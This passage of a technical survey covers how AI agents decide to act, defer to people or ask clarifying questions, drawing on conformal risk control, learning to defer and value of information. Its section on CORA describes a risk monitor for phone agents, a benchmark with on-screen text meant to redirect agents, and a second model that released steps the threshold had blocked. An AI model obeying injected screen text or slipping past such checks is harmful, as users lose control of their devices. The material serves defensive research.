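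Selective risk is harder to limit because raising the threshold can either increase or decrease it. Suppose an agent ranks 100 actions from safest to riskiest, and the first is wrong but the other 99 are right. Executing only the first gives a selective risk of 100%, and executing all 100 gives 1%. Joint risk is 1% in both cases. The conformal argument requires a loss that never falls as the agent executes more actions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come close to its maximum whatever limit the user sets.

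Several papers from 2026 handle such losses, but with weaker guarantees or added conditions. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts the choice to a list of $m$ thresholds and shows that the risk can exceed the target by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. With 100 thresholds and 1,000 cases, that expression is about 0.07, which is too large to be useful for a 1% limit unless its constant factor is tiny. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) drops the requirement that the loss never falls and instead requires stability, which roughly means that no single calibration case has much effect on the choice of threshold. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) certifies selective risk, coverage and net benefit together, but only for thresholds at which the system accepts at least a set minimum share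 of cases, because selective risk is an average over executed actions and can't be estimated precisely from very few of them.

Bai and Jin instead use calibration data to compute a non-negative number, called an e-value, for each new case. The product of the e-value and the case's unknown loss averages at most 1. If the agent executes only when the e-value is at least $1/\alpha$, the loss from any executed action is at most $\alpha$ times that product, so joint risk is at most $\alpha$. For a batch of cases, they use a similar method to limit the expected average loss per executed case, which suits a shop that settles refunds overnight. For a batch of one, this selective measure equals joint risk because a deferred case counts as zero loss. An agent that has to answer each customer immediately therefore gets no additional protection from it.

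### CORA: a calibrated threshold on a phone

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each step, a model called the Guardian scores the risk of the proposed step between 0 and 1, based on the user's goal, the screen and the recent history. The phone executes the step if the score is no higher than a threshold, which the conformal formula sets from held-out labelled steps.

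A second model, the Diagnostician, handles rejected steps. It writes an explanation, names the type of harm, and either stops the task, asks the user to confirm, or has the agent reconsider, so a rejected step doesn't always reach a person. Both models treat the user's original request as fixed and any text on the screen as untrusted, because a malicious pop-up might contain instructions to do something else.

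Feng and colleagues write that a 1% setting ensures that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, on average. That describes selective risk, but their formula limits joint risk. A 5% limit on joint risk allows about 5.6% of executed actions to be harmful at 90% coverage, and 25% at 20% coverage. The limit also applies to only one step, and a task with many steps gives the agent many chances to do harm.

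In a test on 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit on harm, the formula gave a threshold of 0.952. The phone executed 89.95% of the steps, and 2.42% of all steps were both executed and harmful. Without fixing the user's goal, the formula required a much lower threshold of 0.378 to keep harm under the limit, at 4.19%. Showing the Guardian the proposed step raised coverage from 80.5% to 85.8% at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but made almost no difference after calibration.

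In a separate experiment on the Diagnostician, the same 0.952 threshold gave a harm rate of 5.67%, above the limit. Coverage was also higher, at 93.3%, which suggests that the Diagnostician let through some steps that the threshold had stopped. The conformal guarantee applies only to steps that pass the threshold, so if a second model can release the others, its mistakes add to the total.

The main test used a new benchmark, Phone-Harm, which has 150 harmful tasks written by people and 150 harmless ones. In a third of the harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, the screen contains text meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest, the request is innocent but the agent is liable to make a dangerous mistake. An automated judge, which Feng and colleagues checked against human labels, labels each step as harmful or not, based on what the agent could see at the time.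 They kept the benchmark separate from the training and calibration data, which avoids leakage but means that the benchmark steps are not exchangeable with the calibration steps, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

The results for the 150 harmful tasks compare CORA with AutoGLM, a phone agent, running without it:

| Measure | AutoGLM alone | CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate (harmful steps executed, as a share of all steps) | 3.58% | 4.37% |
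| Harm rate among executed steps | 6.42% | 5.34% |
| "Goal achievement" | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| "Over-intervention" | 1.58% | 19.2% |

CORA did not lower the harm rate. Its selective risk was lower than AutoGLM's, but its joint risk was higher because it executed more steps. The paper's appendix defines "goal achievement" as the share of steps executed, which is coverage, not the share of tasks completed. "Over-intervention" is the share of steps sent to the Diagnostician, whether or not the intervention was needed. It was 0.42% on the harmless tasks, so CORA rarely interrupted ordinary use.

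The comparison with other agents is questionable. An agent with nothing to block it should execute every step it proposes, yet AutoGLM's recorded coverage is 44%. The GPT-5 agent's harm rate is 0.40% of all steps but 0.34% of executed steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions because it would require more executed steps than total steps.

On MobileRisk, a benchmark from another group, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. On 20 harmless tasks from AndroidWorld, which measures task completion, AutoGLM completed 6 alone and 8 with CORA. The gain is encouraging, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that the safeguard helps.

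### Targets that no threshold can meet

Some limits are out of reach however much data the shop collects. Let $\mu$ be the agent's error rate over all proposed actions, and let $p$ be its coverage. If selective risk is at most $\alpha$, executed actions contribute at most $\alpha p$ to $\mu$. Deferred actions contribute at most $1-p$, even if every one of them is wrong. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

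$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends checking this minimum before calibrating anything. In the refund example, $\mu$ is 6%, so a 1% limit means deferring at least 51 of the 1,000 actions. With its current score, the shop has to defer about 500. The other 450 or so are deferred because the score ranks actions imperfectly. A better score could avoid some of those deferrals, but a sharper statistical bound could not.

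Kotte tested open-weight language models on tasks such as picking out names in text and answering factual questions. The smallest model had an error rate of 42% on one name-finding dataset, so with a 10% limit it had to abstain on at least 35.6% of inputs. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, had an error rate of 24% and had to abstain on at least 15.6%. Stronger models will have lower minimums, but the formula applies to them too. The best of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. Thresholds set on one dataset broke the limit in 14 of 16 cases when applied to other datasets on which the model's error rate was above the limit.

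### Guarantees for each group

An agent can meet a limit on average risk and still have a high error rate on one group of cases. Suppose 100 of the 900 executed refunds are for foreign orders and 18 of those are wrong, while only 9 of the 800 domestic refunds are wrong. The overall selective risk is 3%, but it is 18% for foreign orders. If foreign orders doubled to 200 of every 900 executed refunds, the overall risk would rise to about 4.9% with no change in the agent or the threshold.

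Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested a single threshold on multiple-choice questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. After the mix of groups shifted, the threshold exceeded the risk limit in up to 47% of trials. They call the method conformal risk control, but it limits selective risk with a stated confidence, so it is closer to the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv.

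Their remedy sets a threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as a subject and then a difficulty level within it. The model tries the most specific group first and falls back to broader ones. Because every group's limit must hold at once, the method divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups, which increases the data each group needs. For a 1% limit with 95% confidence across five groups, each group needs at least 459 executed cases without an error, compared with 299 for a single threshold.

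On the easier of two benchmarks, the two stronger models (both small, at 4 and 8 billion parameters) never exceeded the limit in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. The version that Salem and colleagues ran also reuses the same calibration data at each level of the hierarchy, so its formal guarantee holds only up to an error term, which averaged under 1% but was about 34% in the worst case on the smaller dataset. On the harder benchmark, the method either refused every question or left at least one group over the limit.

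## Learning to defer: comparing the agent with the person case by case

A deferred refund adds nothing to selective or joint risk, even if the reviewer then approves a mistake. Chow's rule penalizes deferring, but by the same amount however good the reviewer is at that kind of case.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaces the fixed penalty for deferring with the person's own loss on the case. In the paper's example, a model looks for melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. The model is poor at detecting the non-pigmented form of the disease, so under a confidence rule it passes on anyone who might have it. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, those patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. The decision to defer should therefore depend on whether the person would do better, rather than on the model's uncertainty alone.

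### The deferral loss and the optimal rule

Let $h(x)$ be the model's answer to case $x$, $m$ the person's answer and $y$ the right one. Let $a(x)$ be 1 when the system acts and 0 when it defers. With $c + d$ as the fee for consulting the person, the expected loss of the whole system is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a(x)\,\ell(h(x),y) + (1-a(x))\,(\ell(m,y) + c + d)\big].$$

Each case adds either the model's loss or the person's loss plus the fee. As in Chow's derivation, the average is lowest when every case goes to whichever side has the lower expected loss. If the system acts, the best it can do is the conditional risk $\rho(x)$. The optimal rule is therefore

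$$\text{defer if}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(m,y) \mid x] + c + d < \rho(x).$$

If the person's expected loss is the same number $\alpha$ on every case, the left side is constant and the rule becomes Chow's rule with a rejection cost of $\alpha + c + d$. Madras and colleagues prove this equivalence.

The two rules differ when the person is better at some cases than others. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that any wrong decision on a refund claim costs 200, whether the shop pays or refuses wrongly. The fee of 5 is then worth 2.5 percentage points of error. If staff get 8% of claims wrong on average, a shop using Chow's rule might set its rejection cost at 10.5%. Take two kinds of claim:

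| Claim | Agent's error rate | Reviewer's error rate | Reviewer's error rate plus fee | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer says a parcel left on the doorstep never arrived | 30% | 29% | 31.5% | defer | act |
| Tracking shows a delivery, on a route where the courier lost a van | 9% | 1% | 3.5% | act | defer |

The doorstep claims are hard for both the agent and staff, who have the same records. The claims from the other route look easy to the agent, which trusts the tracking data and refuses them, but staff remember the lost van. On a hundred claims of each kind, Chow's rule has an expected loss of 8,100, compared with 6,700 for learning to defer.

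Madras and colleagues tested the idea on real data with simulated decision-makers. One of their datasets, COMPAS, contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. The simulated decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but the researchers flipped its answers with 30% probability for defendants below the mean age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. At every deferral rate, the system that had learned to defer was more accurate than one trained with a fixed rejection cost, because it deferred more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger ones. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either alone. A threshold on the model's confidence could not have targeted deferrals this way, because that confidence doesn't measure how accurate the decision-maker is on each case.

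### Training with a surrogate loss

The deferral loss, like the loss for a separate predictor and rejector, is hard to minimise directly. A small change to a model's parameters usually changes no decisions, so the loss stays flat until a decision flips, and then it jumps. This leaves gradient descent, the usual training method, with no slope to follow. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if the functions that minimise it, given unlimited data and free choice of function, make the same decisions as the optimal rule.

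An inconsistent surrogate loss can produce a system that never defers. This happened in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* when Mozannar and Sontag tried a multi-class version of the loss from *Predict Responsibly* on small photographs. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant, so deferring always looked worse.

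Their own surrogate, for the case without a fee, works as follows.

1. Add one more label, "defer" (written $\perp$), to the $K$ ordinary labels. A network gives each of the $K+1$ labels a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive shares $p$ that sum to 1. The system picks the label with the largest share, and defers if that label is $\perp$.

2. For each training record, which holds a case, its true label and the person's answer, compute
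$$-\log p_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$
The first term falls as the share of the true label rises. The second falls as the share of "defer" rises, but it is present only if the person was right.

3. Average over everything that could happen on case $x$. If $\eta_y$ is the probability that the true label is $y$, and $v$ is the probability that the person is right, the average is
$$-\sum_y \eta_y \log p_y - v \log p_\perp.$$

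4. Find the shares that minimise this average. A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The weights $\eta_y$ sum to 1, so all the weights sum to $1+v$, and
$$p_y = \frac{\eta_y}{1+v}, \qquad p_\perp = \frac{v}{1+v}.$$

5. Compare the shares. They all have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share when $v$ is greater than the largest $\eta_y$. That is the optimal rule without a fee.

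Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being genuine and staff would judge it correctly 85% of the time. The probability of being correct is then 0.70 for paying, 0.30 for refusing and 0.85 for deferring. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.38, 0.16 and 0.46, so the system defers, the option with the largest share. If staff would be right only 60% of the time, the shares are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the system pays.

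Consistency guarantees assume unlimited data and unrestricted models, but in practice both are limited. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier that can't fit all the data, alongside an expert who is perfect on the larger of two groups. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both, whereas one trained together with the deferral rule can be fitted mainly to the group the expert doesn't cover. In 200 simulated trials of a similar set-up, their method beat separately trained estimates of the two error rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. However, the winning version gave the true labels no weight on cases the expert got right, which breaks the consistency guarantee. The consistent version only matched the separate estimates.

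The consistent version helped when data was scarce. With 2,000 training photographs and an expert who knew half the classes, it reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for separately trained networks. It needed fewer examples because one network learned both tasks.

Later papers studied guarantees that hold for a limited family of models. Mao and colleagues bound the extra deferral loss by a function of the gap between the trained model's surrogate loss and the lowest possible. For a logistic surrogate and one expert, a gap of 0.01 guarantees a deferral loss within about 0.28 of the best, provided the family can reach the lowest surrogate loss. That bound is loose for a shop concerned with error rates of 2%. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) instead studies whether minimising the surrogate finds a model that makes no errors together with the expert, when the family contains one.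 Surrogates built on Mozannar and Sontag's don't guarantee this even with a single expert.

### Impossible probabilities and flattened labels

A shop may want to estimate how often its reviewer is right, to compare with the fee or to show to staff. The last step of the derivation provides an estimate, $v = p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$, which holds when training has succeeded completely. But the softmax doesn't keep $p_\perp$ below one half, and if $p_\perp$ is 0.6, the formula gives a 150% chance that the reviewer is right.

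Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes of photograph and guessed on the other five. The estimated probability that the expert was right exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images, and capping it at 1 still left an average calibration error of 7.6 percentage points. Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the expert will be right, so every estimate lies between 0 and 1. The new loss is also consistent, and it cut the calibration error to 3.0 points without reducing accuracy.

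Charging a fee causes another problem. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that a fixed fee $k$ (as a fraction of the cost of an error) adds a term to the surrogate that rewards the model for giving some probability to every label, right or wrong. On a case that the expert gets wrong, the ideal share for label $y$ becomes

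$$p_y = \frac{\eta_y + k}{1 + Kk}.$$

With 100 labels and a fee of 0.1, if the right label is certain, its ideal share is 0.10 and every other label's is 0.009, compared with 1 and 0 without the fee. The optimal decision doesn't change, so the loss remains consistent, but a model trained on limited data can easily confuse labels whose ideal shares are so close. In experiments with 100 classes of photographs, accuracy fell even on the training images as the fee rose. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula is slightly tighter and avoids the extra term on cases the expert gets right, but it underfits on cases the expert gets wrong.

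The effect is much weaker when there are few labels. With only two, pay and refuse, the same fee gives shares of 0.92 and 0.08, so the problem is smaller for a shop that only needs a verdict on each claim than for one that treats every possible tool call as a label. Having several reviewers makes the problem worse. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), underfitting with one expert requires extra conditions, but with several it results from how the loss adds up the experts' terms.

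### Training the deferral rule afterwards

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the underfitting by keeping the fee out of the classifier's training. They propose two methods:

- Threshold correction estimates the label probabilities and the expert's error rate once, with no fee. The system then defers when the model's estimated error exceeds the expert's estimated error plus the fee. An operator can change the fee without retraining anything.
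- Rejector training freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral score. The fee affects the weight on each example when training that score, and leaves the classifier alone.

On photographs, with specialist networks as the experts, threshold correction and rejector training both beat the joint losses at most deferral rates, and threshold correction did slightly better. Rejector training did better on artificial data where a simple model could not estimate the probabilities well. Chow's rule did badly when the system deferred many cases to a specialist, because some of them were cases where the specialist was guessing. It was competitive when the expert was a larger network that was accurate across all classes. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues note in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that a confidence rule does not model the errors of whoever receives the case.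 This omission does little harm if the receiver is about equally good at everything.

Threshold correction works well only if its estimates are accurate. Narasimhan and colleagues prove a bound on the extra loss in which any error in the estimate of the expert's accuracy counts twice. If that estimate is off by 3 percentage points on average, the bound allows up to 6 points of extra loss, more than twice the fee in the refund example.

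Freezing the model suits an agent because a shop usually rents its language model and can't retrain it around the strengths of its staff, though the shop then loses the gain from specialisation. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) also object that if developers fix the classifier first, there may be no deferral rule that satisfies a constraint such as equal treatment of two groups or a cap on deferrals. Charusaie and Samadi instead estimate the label probabilities and the person's chance of being right, then derive the classifier and the deferral rule together from those estimates.

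The order matters for fairness. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets as offensive when they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for a simulated fair expert, and 0.45 for the whole system when a confidence rule divided the tweets between them.

### How much the deferral rule has to know

Nalisnick and colleagues later studied what calibration is needed to hand over cases well. A predictor can be calibrated over all cases together or within finer groups. Delegating a case doesn't change the answer of whoever receives it, so the model and the person each stay as well calibrated as before. It is the rejector that has to be calibrated finely enough to find the groups in which the model is better and those in which the person is.

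For example, suppose an agent decides 85% of claims correctly for both electronics and clothes. The reviewer is right on 95% of electronics claims and 65% of clothes claims, and the shop gets equal numbers of each. A rejector that uses only the reviewer's overall accuracy of 80% would never defer. A rejector that uses the reviewer's accuracy for each product would defer the electronics claims, which would reduce the error rate on them by 10 percentage points for a fee equivalent to 2.5 percentage points.

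The better a reviewer is at telling cases apart, the more finely the rejector has to group them. Nalisnick and colleagues remark that if delegation required a full description of everyone's behaviour, the delegating system could make the predictions itself, without the team.

If staff do better than the agent because of something the system never records, such as a phone call with the customer, the rejector can't pick out the claims where the call matters. It can only learn how good staff are on average at claims that look alike in the records. More records of the same kind won't remove this loss, but the shop could reduce it by logging the calls.

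### Reviewers who receive advice

A person's answer to a case depends on the information they have, but standard learning to defer treats that answer as fixed. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil and colleagues let the system choose both an expert and a source of information to give that expert, such as a retrieved document or extra details of a transaction. The system makes both choices before seeing what the source contains. The total for sending case $x$ to expert $j$ with source $k$ is the expert's expected loss with that source, plus a fee $\beta_j$ for the expert and a fee $\gamma_k$ for the source. The optimal rule finds the source that gives each expert the lowest total, with no source as one of the options, and then picks the expert with the lowest total.

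Without advice, the agent should keep the claim about the doorstep parcels, but advice can reverse that decision. Suppose the shop can buy the courier's photograph of the delivery for 4, equivalent to 2 percentage points of error, and a reviewer with the photograph is wrong only 5% of the time. Deferring with the photograph then costs the equivalent of a 9.5% error rate, compared with 30% for the agent acting alone.

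A natural way to train such a system is to multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source of advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this is inconsistent. In their example, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The first expert without advice is the best choice. But under an exponential version of the product loss, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of their two costs, which gives 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second. The loss therefore favors the second expert, because it counts the first expert's high cost with advice even though the system would never use that option.

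Their replacement uses one expert, working without advice, as a reference. It estimates how often the reference fails, and how often each alternative fails when the reference succeeds and when it fails. If the reference fails 20% of the time, and an alternative fails in 10% of the cases where the reference succeeds and 60% of those where it fails, the alternative's overall error rate is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 20\%$. Every training record shows whether the reference was right, so records without the paid advice still improve the estimates.

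The method requires every expert to answer every training case without advice, and then again with advice. This is easy when the experts are software. A person who has already judged a claim can't judge it fresh a second time, so a shop would need to split its claims among different reviewers. The agent's own proposal also counts as advice, because the reviewer reads it before deciding.

### What an approval log contains

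All of these methods learn from records of the case, the right answer and the person's answer. They differ in the details:

| Source | What the training data must contain | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues | The right answer and a person's answer for each case | Answers may come from many people rather than the one who will review |
| Mozannar and Sontag | The same, as independent draws; one experiment has the person's answers on only part of the data | Consistency needs unrestricted models |
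| Verma and Nalisnick | The right answer and the person's answer for every case | No fee |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | The right answer and the expert's answer for each case | A known, fixed fee and a good base model |
| Charusaie and Samadi | Independent draws of the case, the right answer and the person's answer | Accurate estimates of the probabilities |
| Nalisnick and colleagues | The right answer and a single answer from the person | Person and model are each calibrated for some grouping of cases |
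| Montreuil and colleagues | The right answer, and every expert's answer without advice | Advised answers for at least some sources on each record |

An agent's log usually records the situation, the action the agent proposed, and whether a reviewer approved it, but rarely whether the proposal was right. If a shop treats the reviewer's verdict as the truth, the reviewer is right by definition on every case. The reviewer's loss is then always zero, and the optimal rule reduces to Chow's rule, with the fee alone as the rejection cost. The doorstep claims would all go to staff, who get 29% of them wrong, and none of those errors would appear in the log.

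The log also doesn't show what answer the reviewer would have given alone. Approving a refund of 40 doesn't show that they would have come up with 40, and refusing it doesn't show whether they would have paid 25 or nothing. The shop can still use Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which depends only on whether the person was right. It can count a verdict as right if it approves a correct proposal or blocks a wrong one, so long as someone later checks the proposal. But the resulting estimate describes how well staff review this agent's proposals. A new version of the agent may make subtler mistakes that they catch less often, so the shop would need to collect new verdicts. The theory also assumes that the person's answer takes effect, but a customer who was owed 25 still has nothing after a reviewer blocks a refund of 40.

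Finally, the log has verdicts only for actions that the agent deferred, so it gives little evidence of how staff would do on the rest. A remedy is to send staff a random sample of actions, whatever the deferral rule recommends, and check the right answers afterwards. A model trained on that sample can then estimate how staff would do on other actions. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for 5,000 randomly chosen photographs and none for another 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when the annotator would be wrong, and used its predictions for the other 50,000. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for separate confidence estimates and 95.2% for the simulated annotator alone.

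Even a random sample contains fewer useful records than its size suggests. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with a frozen model, one expert and no fee, only the cases where exactly one of the two is right affect the choice of deferral rule. Suppose a shop has 1,000 refunds on which the agent is wrong 60 times, staff are wrong 50 times, and both are wrong on 20. Staff alone are right on 40 refunds and the agent alone on 30, so only 70 records help determine who should decide. Reviewing all 1,000 costs 5,000 in the units of the refund example, not counting the cost of establishing the right answers.

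## Clarifying questions, approval requests and full handoffs

In learning to defer, the only kind of deferral is one where the expert's answer replaces the system's. An agent can also involve people more narrowly. Suppose a customer with two recent orders, a kettle and a toaster, asks for a refund on "my order". The agent can ask the customer which order they mean. It can pick the kettle and ask staff to approve that refund. Or it can pass the whole conversation to staff and stop working on it.

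An agent asks a clarifying question to get information that it will use to choose its own action. It makes an approval request to have someone accept or reject one action it has proposed. In a full handoff, it passes on the task, including every decision still to be made.

| | What the person gives back | Who has the missing knowledge | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | An answer | Usually whoever set the task | A little of their time and patience |
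| Approval request | Yes or no | Someone who knows the rules and can check the proposal | Review time, delay, and right actions blocked by mistake |
| Full handoff | A finished task | Someone with skill, access or authority that the agent lacks | The time to finish the task and to find out where it stands |

Commercial software also separates questions from approvals. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude agents uses deleting files as an example of an action that needs permission, and choosing a database for a new project as an example of a question. Qoder, whose developer kit works similarly, says the user provides "whether to allow this operation" in an approval and "the actual answer" in a clarification.

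### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out when software should ask before acting. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned the email its user was reading and could open the calendar and draft an appointment. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted this.

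There are four possible outcomes, because the user either wants the appointment ($G$) or doesn't, and the program either acts ($A$) or does nothing ($N$). Horvitz gives each a utility between 0 and 1. Acting has an expected utility of $p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$, and the formula for doing nothing has the same form. The two are equal at

$$p^* = \frac{u(N,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(N,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(N,G)]}.$$

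The numerator is the loss from an unwanted action compared with doing nothing, and the second bracket in the denominator is the gain from a wanted action. The program should act when $p$ is above $p^*$.

Asking the user adds a third line to the comparison. Take these invented utilities:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

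If the program cannot ask the user, it should act when $p$ is above 50%. If it can ask, it should do nothing when $p$ is below 22%, ask between 22% and 86%, and act above 86%. These thresholds depend on the user's situation. LookOut could speak its questions aloud, which would annoy someone on the phone. If that lowers the utilities of asking to 0.8 and 0.3, the program should ask only between 45% and 60%.

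Horvitz also describes ways to avoid both guessing badly and asking a question. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. It also waited longer before offering help with long emails, because people needed more time to read them.

In this scheme, the designer or user must supply the utility of asking as a single number that combines the nuisance of the question with the benefit of the answer, although the benefit can be calculated separately.

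### The value of information

The value of information is the expected utility of the best action after hearing an answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, who apply it to language-model agents, trace it to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer. Let $b$ be the agent's probabilities for the things the user might want, and let $V(b)$ be the expected utility of the best action under those probabilities. If the user gives answer $y$, the probabilities become $b_y$. Then

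$$\text{VoI} = \sum_y P(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b),$$

and the agent should ask when this exceeds the cost of the question.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the customer means the kettle. Refunding the wrong order costs 200, so refunding the kettle now has an expected loss of 20. A reliable answer from the customer would remove that loss, so it is worth 20. A question costs 2, so the agent should ask. In general, if the agent's best guess has a chance $e$ of being wrong, a reliable answer is worth $200e$, and the agent should ask when $e$ exceeds 1%.

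Now suppose the agent instead asks a member of staff to approve the kettle refund. The reviewer sees the same message and the same two orders as the agent, and only the customer knows which order they meant. However good the reviewer's judgement, approving the refund leaves the chance of error at 10%, so the request only adds 5 to the expected loss.

Answers can also be wrong, and *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, concludes that asking doesn't guarantee a perfect recommendation. If customers name the wrong order 3% of the time, the answer is worth $200(e - 0.03)$, so asking is worthwhile only when $e$ is above 4%. An answer that can't change the action is worth nothing, however uncertain the agent is about it. If the shop refunds unopened kettles whatever the reason, asking for the reason only wastes the customer's time.

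A refund claim can involve doubts that no single person can settle. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has picked the wrong order and, separately, a 10% chance that policy forbids the refund. The reviewer is always right about policy but doesn't know which order the customer meant.

| Choice | Cost of asking | Expected loss from a wrong refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund now | 0 | 56 | 56 |
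| Ask the customer | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Ask the reviewer | 5 | 36 | 41 |
| Ask both | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A full handoff would also settle both doubts. If an employee's time to take over and finish the task is worth 15 and the delay costs 1, the handoff costs 16. The question and one approval cost less, at 7, but if the task needed three approvals, the total would be 17.

Sometimes the agent can find the answer without asking anyone. In a case study in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents have four suppliers to choose from and must pick the cheapest one that can meet a deadline, but they don't know the deadline. They can search a packet of documents, which may not contain the answer, or ask a person whose limited attention is shared among several tasks. A refund agent might find in the shop's records that the toaster hasn't shipped yet, which makes the kettle a much safer guess.

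### Estimating the value with a language model

In the refund example, the probabilities are given. Dong and colleagues have the language model estimate them, as follows:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. For each candidate question, which has a fixed set of possible answers, it predicts how likely each answer is.
3. It adds each answer to the conversation as though the user had given it, and estimates the probabilities again.
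4. It calculates the value of each question and subtracts the cost. If the best question has a positive net value, the agent asks it, and otherwise it acts.

The test tasks were guessing an animal from a set of 100, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from doctor-patient conversations, predicting which flight a traveller would choose, and shopping online from requests with details removed. The method was compared with four others. One never asked questions, another asked a fixed number, a third was prompted to ask when unsure, and the last asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

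A correct diagnosis was worth 10 times as much as a correct animal. At the same cost per question, the method asked for longer in the diagnosis task, whereas a single confidence threshold ignores the difference in stakes. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on animals and diagnoses combined show where it failed:

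| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The abstract presents the 1.36-point gain as a high-cost result, but it came at the middle cost, and the method lost at the two highest. At a cost of 0.20, the best policy was never to ask, which scores 0. The method could have done the same, so it must have overestimated the value of its questions. The model's probabilities are a likely cause, since they were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals. The comparison also favors the rivals, because their settings were the best of nine for each cost, and a shop wouldn't know the best setting in advance.

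### When the answer arrives

The value of an answer falls as the agent does more work on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a bound:

$$\text{VoI}(t) \le \text{VoI}(0)\,(1 - C(t)),$$

where $C(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing information. If six of the first ten actions depended on it, at most 40% of the original value is left. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions.

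To measure the effect, they took 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it partway through. They disabled the agents' tool for asking questions, so the timing didn't depend on whether an agent noticed the gap. The information arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions a fully informed agent needed. With four models and three attempts per condition, there were more than 6,000 runs.

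Each figure below is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools in short tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair. "Goal" means the request left out what to produce, and "input" means it left out which data or file to use.

| Missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
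| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

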